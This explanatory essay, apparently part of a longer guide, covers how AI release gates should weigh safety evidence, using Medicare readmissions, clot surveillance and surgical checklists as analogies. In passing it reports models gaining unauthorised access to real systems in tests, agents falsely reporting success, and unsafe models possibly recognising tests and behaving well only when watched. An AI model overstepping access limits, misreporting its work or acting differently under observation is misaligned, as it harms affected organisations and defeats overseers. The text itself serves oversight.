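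A reviewer can limit how much a clean test result should raise their confidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the whole series of tests and behave well throughout. The probability of a clean result from an unsafe model is then at least 30%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, however many trials the testers run. A reviewer who was 80% confident before the tests shouldn't go above about 93% based on these tests alone. To justify more confidence, the developer has to make the tests harder to recognise or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as proof that it lacks access to the files it might delete.

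### Could the evidence have come out badly?

Evidence should raise confidence in a system's safety only if its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that a safe system would be more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. If an unsafe system would have produced the same record just as often, the ratio is 1 and confidence should not change. Evidence therefore supports safety only when it could have come out badly, and supports it more strongly when an unsafe system would probably have produced a bad result.

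| Evidence submitted | What an unsafe agent would probably have produced | Does it raise confidence in safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's name in every log | The same name | No |
| An old test report in a new format | The same report | No |
| A signature from a reviewer who signs everything | The same signature | No |
| 598 realistic tasks without a forbidden deletion | At least one deletion | Yes |
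| A failed attempt to open a blocked network connection | An open connection, if the block doesn't work | Yes, for that safeguard |

Relabelling, rescoring or summarising an old report cannot add information about the system that wasn't in the original results, according to the data processing inequality from information theory. Reformatting is still worth doing because it may help a reviewer find a problem that was already there, but a tidier report is no reason to think the agent is safer.

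Some records have no value as evidence of safety but make other evidence usable. A model's version number, for example, lets the 598 clean trials count in full for the model awaiting release, but it should not affect the decision if there are no trials.

Bad results must also reach the people who decide. If a team runs an honest test but would quietly drop it after a failure, they will see only good reports, whether or not the system is safe. The gate's owner can prevent this by having each team register its tests before running them and account for every one afterwards.

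*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines probative blindness as a safety activity reassuring people without giving them good reason to be reassured. Rae and Alexander found it in everyday safety work and in the history of accidents. An honest team can work hard on an analysis without noticing that it would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous system. The independent sign-off of the Nimrod safety case fits the definition, since an adviser that hadn't read the reports would have signed just as readily for a worse aircraft.

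A gate's owner can check for probative blindness by asking how likely an unsafe system is to produce the failing result the team agreed on beforehand. If the team doesn't know, it can find out by running the test on a copy of the system with a seeded fault, a defect added on purpose.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI treat a system as safe to deploy because its developers couldn't find problems with it at the time. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions they made throughout the design, and testing is only one part of their argument. This is a good reason not to depend on tests alone, especially for harms too rare to show up in any practical number of trials. But a record of design decisions can provide as little evidence of safety as a bad test if nobody used the analysis to make those decisions.

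### Keeping risk and evidence strength apart

Other fields rate a product separately from the evidence about it, so that the two aren't confused. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has one set of requirements for what a product must do and another for how thoroughly evaluators check it. The seven levels of checking run from EAL1, which involves basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level doesn't mean the product protects against more threats. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 against requirements that assumed its users weren't hostile, so the rating gave buyers fairly good evidence of a modest level of security.

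Many panels that write treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE. They rate their certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and report it separately from the size of the treatment's effect. They lower the rating if, for example, the studies were biased or the patients in them differed from those the guideline covers. Better evidence can weaken the case for a treatment. If a drug harms people, larger and more careful trials will make the panel more certain that doctors shouldn't prescribe it.

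*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to make the same separation for AI. It compares a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and such predictions are right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecast is, not how much sunshine there will be. Similarly, a developer can have little confidence in an argument that a model poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in an argument that the risk is below a stated limit.

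High confidence is hard to reach when an argument has many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety case which argued that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The conclusion depended on seven components all being true. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A developer could raise that figure by giving several different arguments for the same claim, but not by making the file longer.

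Averaging scores for risk and evidence removes the distinction between them. Suppose a gate marks an agent out of 100 for behaviour and out of 100 for evidence, and requires an average of 70. An agent that earns 45 for behaviour can pass by raising its evidence mark from 60 to 95. Each extra evidence point makes up for one lost behaviour point, and giving behaviour more weight only increases the number of evidence points needed. The overall score in *AgentStripes* allows a similar trade.

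An upper bound on the failure rate also depends on both the agent's behaviour and the amount of testing, but more testing can't make up for a high failure rate. If an agent's true failure rate is 3%, more trials will reduce the uncertainty and bring the bound closer to 3%, but the agent will keep failing a gate set at 0.5%.

The gate can apply this in two steps. It first checks whether the results show that the risk is above the limit, in which case only a change to the system, or to how people can use it, should get the release through. If the results don't show this, the gate then checks whether there is enough evidence to conclude that the risk is below the limit. For a limit of 0.5%, the decisions would look like this:

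| Results | Plausible failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 trials | Up to 3% | Hold the release and test more |
| No failures in 598 trials | Up to 0.5% | Release |
| 30 failures in 1,000 trials | About 2% to 4% | Hold the release until the developer reduces the risk |
| 30 failures in 1,000 trials, with complete logs | About 2% to 4% | Hold the release until the developer reduces the risk |

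This rule lets weak evidence block a release but never lets strong evidence compensate for a bad result. Rare harms are a further reason to be strict about bad results. Kaur calculates that when testers are trying to distinguish a harm rate of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000, a single harmful output in 520 prompts carries about 26 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a clean run with no harmful outputs. The clean run is stronger evidence only for more common harms, such as those that occur in 1% of responses.

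A developer may still have a good reason to challenge a bad result. If the program that graded the coding agent counted deletions the user had approved as failures, some of the 30 failures were recorded by mistake. The developer should then correct the grader and rerun it on all 1,000 trials, including the 970 that passed, because it may also have missed deletions the user hadn't approved.

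## Measuring whether outcomes changed or only the records

Correcting a faulty grader changes an agent's score without changing the agent, and improving the logging can do the same. If a release changes both the agent and its logging, the new score mixes the two effects. The team can separate them by scoring the old agent with the new logging and the new agent with the old logging.

### The four-way comparison

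Suppose reviewers using the old logs found 4 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks in a coding agent. The developer releases a new version with better logs, and reviewers now find 8, so the agent looks twice as harmful. When the developer runs the old version with the new logs, reviewers find 10, so the new version takes a fifth fewer harmful actions than the old one.

| Harmful actions found per 1,000 tasks | Old logs | New logs |
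|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 10 |
| New version | 3.2 | 8 |

The 3.2 is the expected count if the old logs show 40% of harmful actions in both versions. Differences along a row come from the records, because the agent stays the same, while differences down a column come from the agent's behaviour, because the records stay the same. Better logs multiplied the count by 2.5 and better behaviour multiplied it by 0.8, so it doubled (2.5 × 0.8 = 2).

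With subtraction, the size of each effect depends on which change the team makes first. If it changes the logs first, the new logs add 6 to the recorded harm and the agent's new behaviour removes 2. If it changes the agent first, the new behaviour removes only 0.8 and the new logs add 4.8. The net increase is 4 either way, but a one-fifth reduction in harm is a smaller number when the logs record less of it. Percentages avoid this problem as long as the old logs miss the same share of harm in both versions of the agent.

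It is easy to skip measuring the new version with the old logs, but that result can reveal a problem that the other three do not. Suppose it were 1 instead of 3.2. Measured harm would have fallen by 75% in the old logs but by 20% in the new ones. If the new logs capture everything the old ones did, harmful actions visible in the old logs fell from 4 to 1, while those visible only in the new logs rose from 6 to 7. The team would have mainly fixed failures that reviewers could already find.

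The comparison works for evidence scores too. In Solozobov's billing-agent pair, the agent stayed the same, so the records account for the whole rise.

A team can often get all four results from two sets of runs:

1. Fix the tasks, the definition of a harmful action and the graders before anyone sees a result.
2. Run both versions on those tasks with the new logs.
3. Score both sets of runs from the full logs.
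4. Remove everything the old logs would not have recorded, and score both sets again.

This shortcut assumes that the new instrumentation records the agent's behavior without affecting it. If the instrumentation does affect the agent, for example by slowing it down or letting it detect a monitor, the team needs separate runs with the old instrumentation.

Chance is a bigger obstacle because, with only 1,000 tasks per version, a drop from 10 harmful actions to 8 is compatible with a true change of anywhere from about ten fewer per 1,000 tasks to six more. The team would need about 35,000 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The team can measure the effect of the logs with far fewer tasks because it scores the same runs twice, which cancels out random variation in the agent's behavior.

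The comparison shows whether the agent improved, but the gate's owner still has to decide whether it is safe enough. Suppose the gate allows 5 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks. The old version passed with 4 recorded, and the new one fails with 8. If the owner meant the limit to apply to actual harm, both versions fail and the old one should never have passed. Raising the limit to 12.5 would keep the gate as strict as it was in practice, but the owner would knowingly accept far more harm than it intended. Blocking only the new version would leave customers with the old one, which is more harmful.

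### When nobody can run the old system

A developer may no longer be able to run the old version, for instance because another company has retired the underlying model. If the developer kept full recordings of the old runs, it can apply its new detection methods to them, but it can't recover anything the old instrumentation didn't capture.

The team can also record the new version with both the old and new logs for a while. If reviewers find 3.2 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks with the old logs and 8 with the new ones, the new logs reveal 2.5 times as many. Multiplying the old version's count of 4 by 2.5 gives an estimate of 10 with the new logs. This estimate assumes that the old logs missed the same share of harm in both versions. If the two versions make different kinds of mistakes, the team should calculate a separate ratio for each kind.

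Without old recordings or a period of overlap, the team can't recover the old rate. *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures* has this problem in its data on blood clots in patients who had broken a shinbone near the knee. Doctors scanned the earlier patients only if they had symptoms, and scanned the later ones under a protocol. The study attributes most of the difference in detected clots to the scanning, and cautions that the comparison is between two diagnostic strategies rather than two levels of risk. A developer in the same position should mark a break in its figures and claim no trend across it.

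### Readmissions to American hospitals

The best-studied case of records changing an outcome measure comes from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and from October 2012 Medicare cut payments to hospitals if too many patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia returned within 30 days. Early studies reported that the program was very successful. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a commentary on the research by Ody and Cutler (2019), cites one study which found that readmissions for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015.

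Medicare adjusts hospitals' readmission rates because some hospitals treat sicker patients. It uses patients' age, sex and recorded diagnoses to predict how many will return, then compares that prediction with the number who do. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients return every year, but the hospital starts listing more diagnoses and the predicted share rises from 20% to 22%. Its adjusted rate falls to about 18.2% (20% × 20/22), although just as many patients return.

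Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues used 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014 to compare 3,259 hospitals that faced readmission penalties with 1,115 that did not. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% in the first group and 20% in the second. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that they attributed 63% of the apparent reduction in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses. They could not tell how much of this was gaming, because hospitals might have exaggerated their patients' illnesses after the penalties or recorded them incompletely before.

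Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), found a more ordinary explanation in a change to the electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnosis codes, and 81% of admissions in November 2010 used nine or ten. Medicare then introduced a form with room for 25, and by January 2011, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more. Because the new form came soon after Congress passed the penalties, its effect was easy to confuse with theirs.

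Nobody could add the missing diagnoses to the old claims, so Ody and colleagues scored the new patients using only the first nine codes on each claim. Their main sample had about 7 million admissions to 3,350 hospitals. With all the codes, readmissions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster between the law's passage and the first penalties than before the law passed. With nine codes, the difference was 0.54 points, or 48% less.

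The way researchers shorten the new records affects the result. Ody and Cutler describe how Tsugawa and colleagues tested three ways to handle the extra codes. Keeping all of them made patients look sicker after the change, while keeping eight secondary diagnoses at random made them look healthier. Keeping the first eight worked best, because hospitals tend to list the most important conditions first. An AI team should likewise reproduce what its old logger would have kept. If that logger stored only the first 50 tool calls, the team should keep the first 50 rather than a random 50.

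#### How much of the remaining fall was real

Even with nine codes, readmissions fell by an extra 1.35 percentage points over the 30 months before the penalties began. But they fell by a similar proportion for conditions and hospitals that the penalties didn't cover. Ody and colleagues concluded that either the programme had no effect or it reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

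MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, is more favourable to the programme. MedPAC cites raw readmission rates, which extra diagnosis codes can't change. Between 2010 and 2016 these fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. MedPAC also argues that patients really were getting sicker on average, because hospitals had stopped admitting many milder cases. This is a reasonable objection to reading the 63% figure as if every extra diagnosis were a change in paperwork. Sicker patients explain less of the jump that Ody and colleagues found, since patients across the country did not suddenly become sicker when the form changed.

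Joshi and colleagues also pointed out that Medicare penalised hospitals for high past rates, some of which were high by chance and would have fallen anyway. Ody and Cutler compare this to giving a driver a speeding ticket on a day when they happened to go unusually fast. When Joshi and colleagues pretended that the programme had started three years early, the hospitals with high rates appeared to respond to the imaginary penalties. They estimated that this regression to the mean explained 74% to 86% of the penalised hospitals' greater improvement. Similarly, an agent that a gate blocks after one bad test will probably score better next time even if nobody fixes it, so the team should retest the old version alongside the new one instead of reusing the score that got it blocked.

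Later studies disagree about the penalties' effects. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and a fall in deaths from heart attacks, to hospitals' responses. Better care explains about half of the decrease in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, find that the programme had little effect and that many earlier methods were invalid. This dispute is mostly about what caused the real part of the decline, not how much the new claim form exaggerated the decline.

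Gupta's finding about selective admission also shows why holding the records constant isn't always enough. A hospital can reduce readmissions by keeping returning patients under "observation", without formally admitting them. Researchers can check for this by counting observation stays together with readmissions. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that this barely changed the result, with the decline steepening by 0.39 percentage points a year instead of 0.41. A reviewer of a coding agent could count deletions labelled "approved by the user" along with the harmful ones. If approved deletions rise as harmful ones fall, someone should read a few of the approvals.

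### Hospitals that look for blood clots find them

More scanning makes hospitals look worse on blood clots, whereas more diagnoses made them look better on readmissions. Clots in the veins are a dangerous complication of surgery, and many cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital that scans more patients will find more of them.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often each used scans that can find clots.

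| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |

They also rated hospitals on features that suggest good care, such as accreditations. The top quarter gave the recommended treatment to prevent clots slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), so a patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could easily have picked a worse one.

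Hospitals that scan more might report more clots because their patients are sicker. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, tested this with clinical data and more detailed adjustment for risk. The amount of scanning was still the dominant influence on a hospital's clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with that rate. They advised against using the clot rate for public reporting or payment.

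Some of the extra clots may not matter much. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared sixteen studies that reported how many patients had lung scans. Differences in scanning accounted for 69% of the variation in how many lung clots of any size the studies found, but only 14% for clots outside the smallest branches of the arteries, which could easily be chance. Sixteen studies can't rule out an effect on the count of larger clots, but the result makes sense because doctors are less likely to miss a serious clot. An AI gate should likewise report severe harms separately. Better logs might double the number of recorded permission errors, but they should change the count of customers who lose a whole database much less.

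### The dilemma for AI gates

When a release gate scores incident counts, developers get worse scores for detecting more incidents. In the coding-agent example, the team would have scored better by keeping its old logs. Scoring the logs instead avoids that incentive, but an agent with 8 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks then gets the same score as one with 80.

In the extreme case of the first error, a gate passes a system without examining any cases. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that counted violations among the cases that had produced a result and passed the release if it found none. For two weeks, it followed this rule and passed releases when it had examined no cases. Requiring a minimum number of examined cases would have prevented this.

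Public figures on AI incidents also depend on how well incidents are detected and reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several such figures into an index for insurers, warns that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, and that their criteria can change over time. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is counted only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and a database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If 80% of the incidents reaching each of these six stages passed it, only 26% would enter the database (0.8⁶). Better detection could therefore raise the total even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

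Anthropic's figures changed in this way in 2026. In July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to SecurityWeek, the scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR's investigation. That batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

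The number of disclosed incidents rose by a third because Anthropic searched more transcripts. A chart by disclosure date would show a new incident after July, although the break-in happened months before the first announcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further search, which used automated monitors on transcripts from other recent evaluations. That search found several setup faults in test environments that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside those environments. A release gate that scored the number of problems found would have given Anthropic a reason to stop searching after the first scan.

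### Partial remedies

The gate's owner can remove much of the penalty for looking harder for problems by keeping the detection effort the same for every version. Each version goes through the same tasks, with the same logs, detector and hours of human review. The team can still improve its logs, but it then rescores the old version with the new logs and updates the baseline. This works better in tests than in real use, where customers change what they ask for and report problems more readily after a news story. Every comparison also misses any harm that the fixed method can't detect.

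*Random sampling* helps to estimate what the logs miss. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks, and its logs lead reviewers to 800 with a harmful action. The reviewers then thoroughly examine a random 2,000 of the remaining 99,200 tasks and find four more. This suggests that the logs missed about 198 harmful tasks (4/2,000 × 99,200) and revealed about 80% of the total. With only four cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. Rereading an incomplete log would only repeat its omissions, so the reviewers also need other evidence, such as a comparison of a user's files before and after each task.

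Reviewers can learn little about rare harms from either a random sample or a fixed set of test prompts. They have to rely more on severe outcomes that are hard to miss, and on tests designed to provoke those harms.

A third remedy is to use an independent record, one not written by the system or team being judged. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their cars' total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the media. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, which rose to at most 0.199 after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months. The database held zero to four incidents a month, while the official count went as high as 22.

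The companies still write the Californian reports, so these are less independent than police or insurance records would be, but the law sets the criteria and penalises companies that don't comply. The reports' mileage figures also allow readers to calculate an incident rate. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although the trend was weak enough to be chance. An agent's developer should report the number of tasks alongside the number of incidents for the same reason.

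For a coding agent, the customer's backups could show which files disappeared, and for a payments agent, the bank's ledger could show where the money went. These records don't depend on the developer's own logging, so improving that logging can't raise the number of incidents counted from them. But the ledger doesn't show whether anyone approved a payment, so the reviewer may still need the agent's own log.

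## Checking whether logging and paperwork themselves prevent harm

A developer accused of gaming a gate by adding logs can fairly reply that a log can prevent harm if someone or something acts on it in time. A bank that notices a strange payment within the hour may be able to recall the money. If a coding agent's log sets off an alarm when the agent starts deleting files, an engineer or a program can stop the agent before it finishes. Users are then safer, even though the model hasn't changed. Whether the reply holds for a particular release depends on what happens after the log entry appears.

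### From a log entry to a prevented harm

Three things have to go right. The log has to cover the harmful action, a person or a monitor has to recognise it as harmful, and someone has to step in before the damage becomes permanent. Expressed as shares, these give a simple formula:

remaining harm = original harm × (1 − coverage × detection × timely response)

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that appear in the log. Detection is the share of logged harmful actions that the monitor catches, and timely response is the share of caught actions that someone stops in time. Each share counts only the actions that reached that step, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

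Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, and its monitor detects 60% of those that are logged. The developer then starts logging all of the agent's actions instead of a third of them.

| Harmful actions that cause damage, per 1,000 tasks | Log covers one third | Log covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | 10 | 10 |
| The team stops 90% of detected actions in time | 8.2 | 4.6 |

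Tripling the coverage does not reduce harm if nobody responds. With a timely response 90% of the time, it cuts the remaining harm from 10 × (1 − 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 8.2 to 10 × (1 − 1 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 4.6, and the gate should credit that reduction.

The figure of 4.6 for remaining harm assumes that the team can keep up with the alerts. Three times as much logging may produce three times as many alerts, and if the same two people have to handle them all, they may stop only 30% of the detected actions in time. The remaining harm would then return to 8.2.

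How quickly monitoring must work to prevent harm depends on the harm. An alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for monitoring models in training, could interrupt a break-in that takes a day. But an agent can delete a folder in a second, so only an automatic block or a good backup would help. A log can also prevent later harm if engineers read it and fix the cause. The agent itself then takes fewer harmful actions, which the developer can show with an ordinary test of behaviour.

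A reviewer can ask for records of each step.

| Step | Records to ask for | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of everything the agent has permission to do, showing which actions the log captures, and a count from an outside source such as the payment provider | The provider counted more payments than the log contains |
| Detection | The results of staged incidents, including the ones the monitor missed, and the number of false alarms | Every staged incident resembles one that the monitor's developers used to build it |
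| Timely response | The times of the action, the alert, the first human reading and the intervention, and the point at which the damage became permanent | Staff close alerts in batches, or nobody on duty has authority to stop the agent |

The gate's owner can also test all three at once by staging incidents and counting how many the team stops before the damage becomes permanent. A small exercise gives only a rough estimate. If the team stops 11 of 20 incidents, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 77%.

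### What AI developers record and what they act on

Agent developers have made more progress on recording what agents do than on acting on those records. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, examined the public documentation of twelve agent systems. Eleven captured the output of the agent's tools, nine captured changes to files, and seven kept structured logs. Only two documented a gate that rejects the agent's work until the evidence passes a check. These were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate depends largely on automated tests its users have written, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product. Other developers may have checks that they don't describe in public.

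A gate can turn a record into a control by blocking actions that the record doesn't support. If a program reruns the tests and rejects any patch that fails them, the agent can't finish the job just by claiming that the patch works. Similarly, a payment system can refuse to send money without a valid approval on file. These record requirements change what the agent can do, so a reviewer should count them as behaviour criteria.

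Checking at the end comes too late to prevent some harms. Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system reported success although its work was wrong, incomplete or harmful. They argue that checking the right evidence would have kept people from accepting these reports. But they acknowledge that only an earlier barrier, such as restricted permissions, a sandbox or human approval, can prevent an agent from destroying something.

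They also judged that working controls around the model could have fully prevented 40 of 52 publicly reported incidents. But they were arguing for such controls, and a real control might have failed. The 40 incidents are better evidence of where developers could have put controls than of how well those controls would have worked.

In two incidents from 2026, oversight failed before anyone could respond. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so coverage was zero. Anthropic had the transcripts of its own model's January break-in but didn't detect it until August, far too late to stop it.

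Nobody can work out from two known failures how often developers act on their alerts. A gate's owner should ask the developer for its own figures on every serious alert over a fixed period, including those nobody followed up.

### Why surgical checklists worked in one study and not in another

Medicine has better data on whether a required procedure prevents harm. The surgical team confirms the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The timing matters because a team that notices before the incision that the patient hasn't had an antibiotic can still give one.

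Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the effects of adopting checklists across the province. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

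| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after, at 101 hospitals |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| How hospitals introduced it | A local leader, feedback on weaknesses, and a visit from the researchers | Mostly with some education, but no compulsory team training |
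| Evidence of use | Data on six steps of care | Hospitals' own reports of compliance |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The policy would have passed a gate based on that figure.

In the eight-hospital study, the teams changed how they treated patients. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals changed where staff gave the antibiotics. At one hospital, that share rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

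But another hospital's results fit this explanation less well. Its teams were already carrying out all six steps for 94% of patients, and that figure hardly changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped in ways the six steps didn't capture. The staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though the overall improvement didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room.

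*Incomplete use* is the explanation for the Ontario result that matters most for release gates. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Research published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) also found that teams performed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the operations observed. It linked always stopping at the checklist's three points to averting complications, but this, like the Dutch finding, is a correlation.

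In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted Ontario's compliance figures and said that even full compliance probably wouldn't have shown an effect within three months. He thought the mandate was premature because regulation works best once a practice of proven value has become normal.

Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate at the earlier study's eight hospitals after they adopted it, and about 61% of its procedures were on outpatients, compared with about 10% in that study. Even in the earlier study, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in high-income countries could have been chance.

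The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and hospitals that see improvements are more likely to publish their results. A review of 25 studies reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Some Canadian doctors who had led the checklist's introduction objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. They knew the programme well, but they had also spent years promoting it.

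The Ontario confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That is compatible with a modest benefit from checklists, but not with the near-halving at the eight hospitals. The main lesson for a release gate is that hospitals can report 98% compliance while patient outcomes change very little. An AI developer that presents a completed release checklist should be able to say how often an item has held up a release and what the team changed before going ahead.

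### Safety certificates and inspections

A similar question applies to the certification of whole organisations. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. A workplace could be certified by adopting the required procedures, without reaching any particular injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification. To separate this from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

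A Danish study found no such effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no improvement after certification when it counted all reportable accidents.

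The two results may conflict less than they appear to. If companies made their workplaces safer while preparing for the certificate, a comparison that starts two years before certification might miss part of the benefit. Dyreborg and colleagues accept this as possible, along with the simpler explanation that safer companies are more likely to seek certification. The studies also cover different countries and kinds of injury, and a new safety system can change how many injuries a company records as well as how many occur.

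Both studies found that certified workplaces were safer on average, so a customer choosing between two suppliers could reasonably prefer the certified one. They reached different conclusions about whether getting certified makes a workplace safer, which a gate's owner needs to know before making a certificate compulsory. If certified companies are safer only because safe companies volunteer, compulsory certification will certify the others without making them safer.

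The evidence for inspections is stronger. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%. The true effects could plausibly be as small as 2% and 8%.

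The study was only partly a randomised experiment, though it is often described as one. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the research, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. The review therefore rates the evidence as moderate. Still, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

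The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected within the next three years, which would make the effect look smaller.

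*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection reduces serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. It also estimates that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the highest expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

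An inspector looks at the machines as well as the file, and can make the employer fix what is wrong. A gate's owner can copy this cheaply by having someone spot-check running agents, starting with those likely to do the most damage, as long as the inspector doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The effects are modest, so the owner shouldn't expect too much. If an agent takes 10 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, a 9% reduction would leave about 9.

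### When paperwork displaces safety work

Every record takes time to make, often from people who would otherwise be preventing harm. Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for work done in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, credits a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues with defining the problem and identifying three ways it grows. Organisations duplicate checks, apply rules where they don't belong, and spell out simple tasks in too much detail. An AI company would make the second mistake if it required the same approval forms for an agent that summarises meetings as for one that transfers money.

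Clutter accumulates because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. People add forms after an accident or an outside demand, but they rarely have occasion to check whether the old ones still help.

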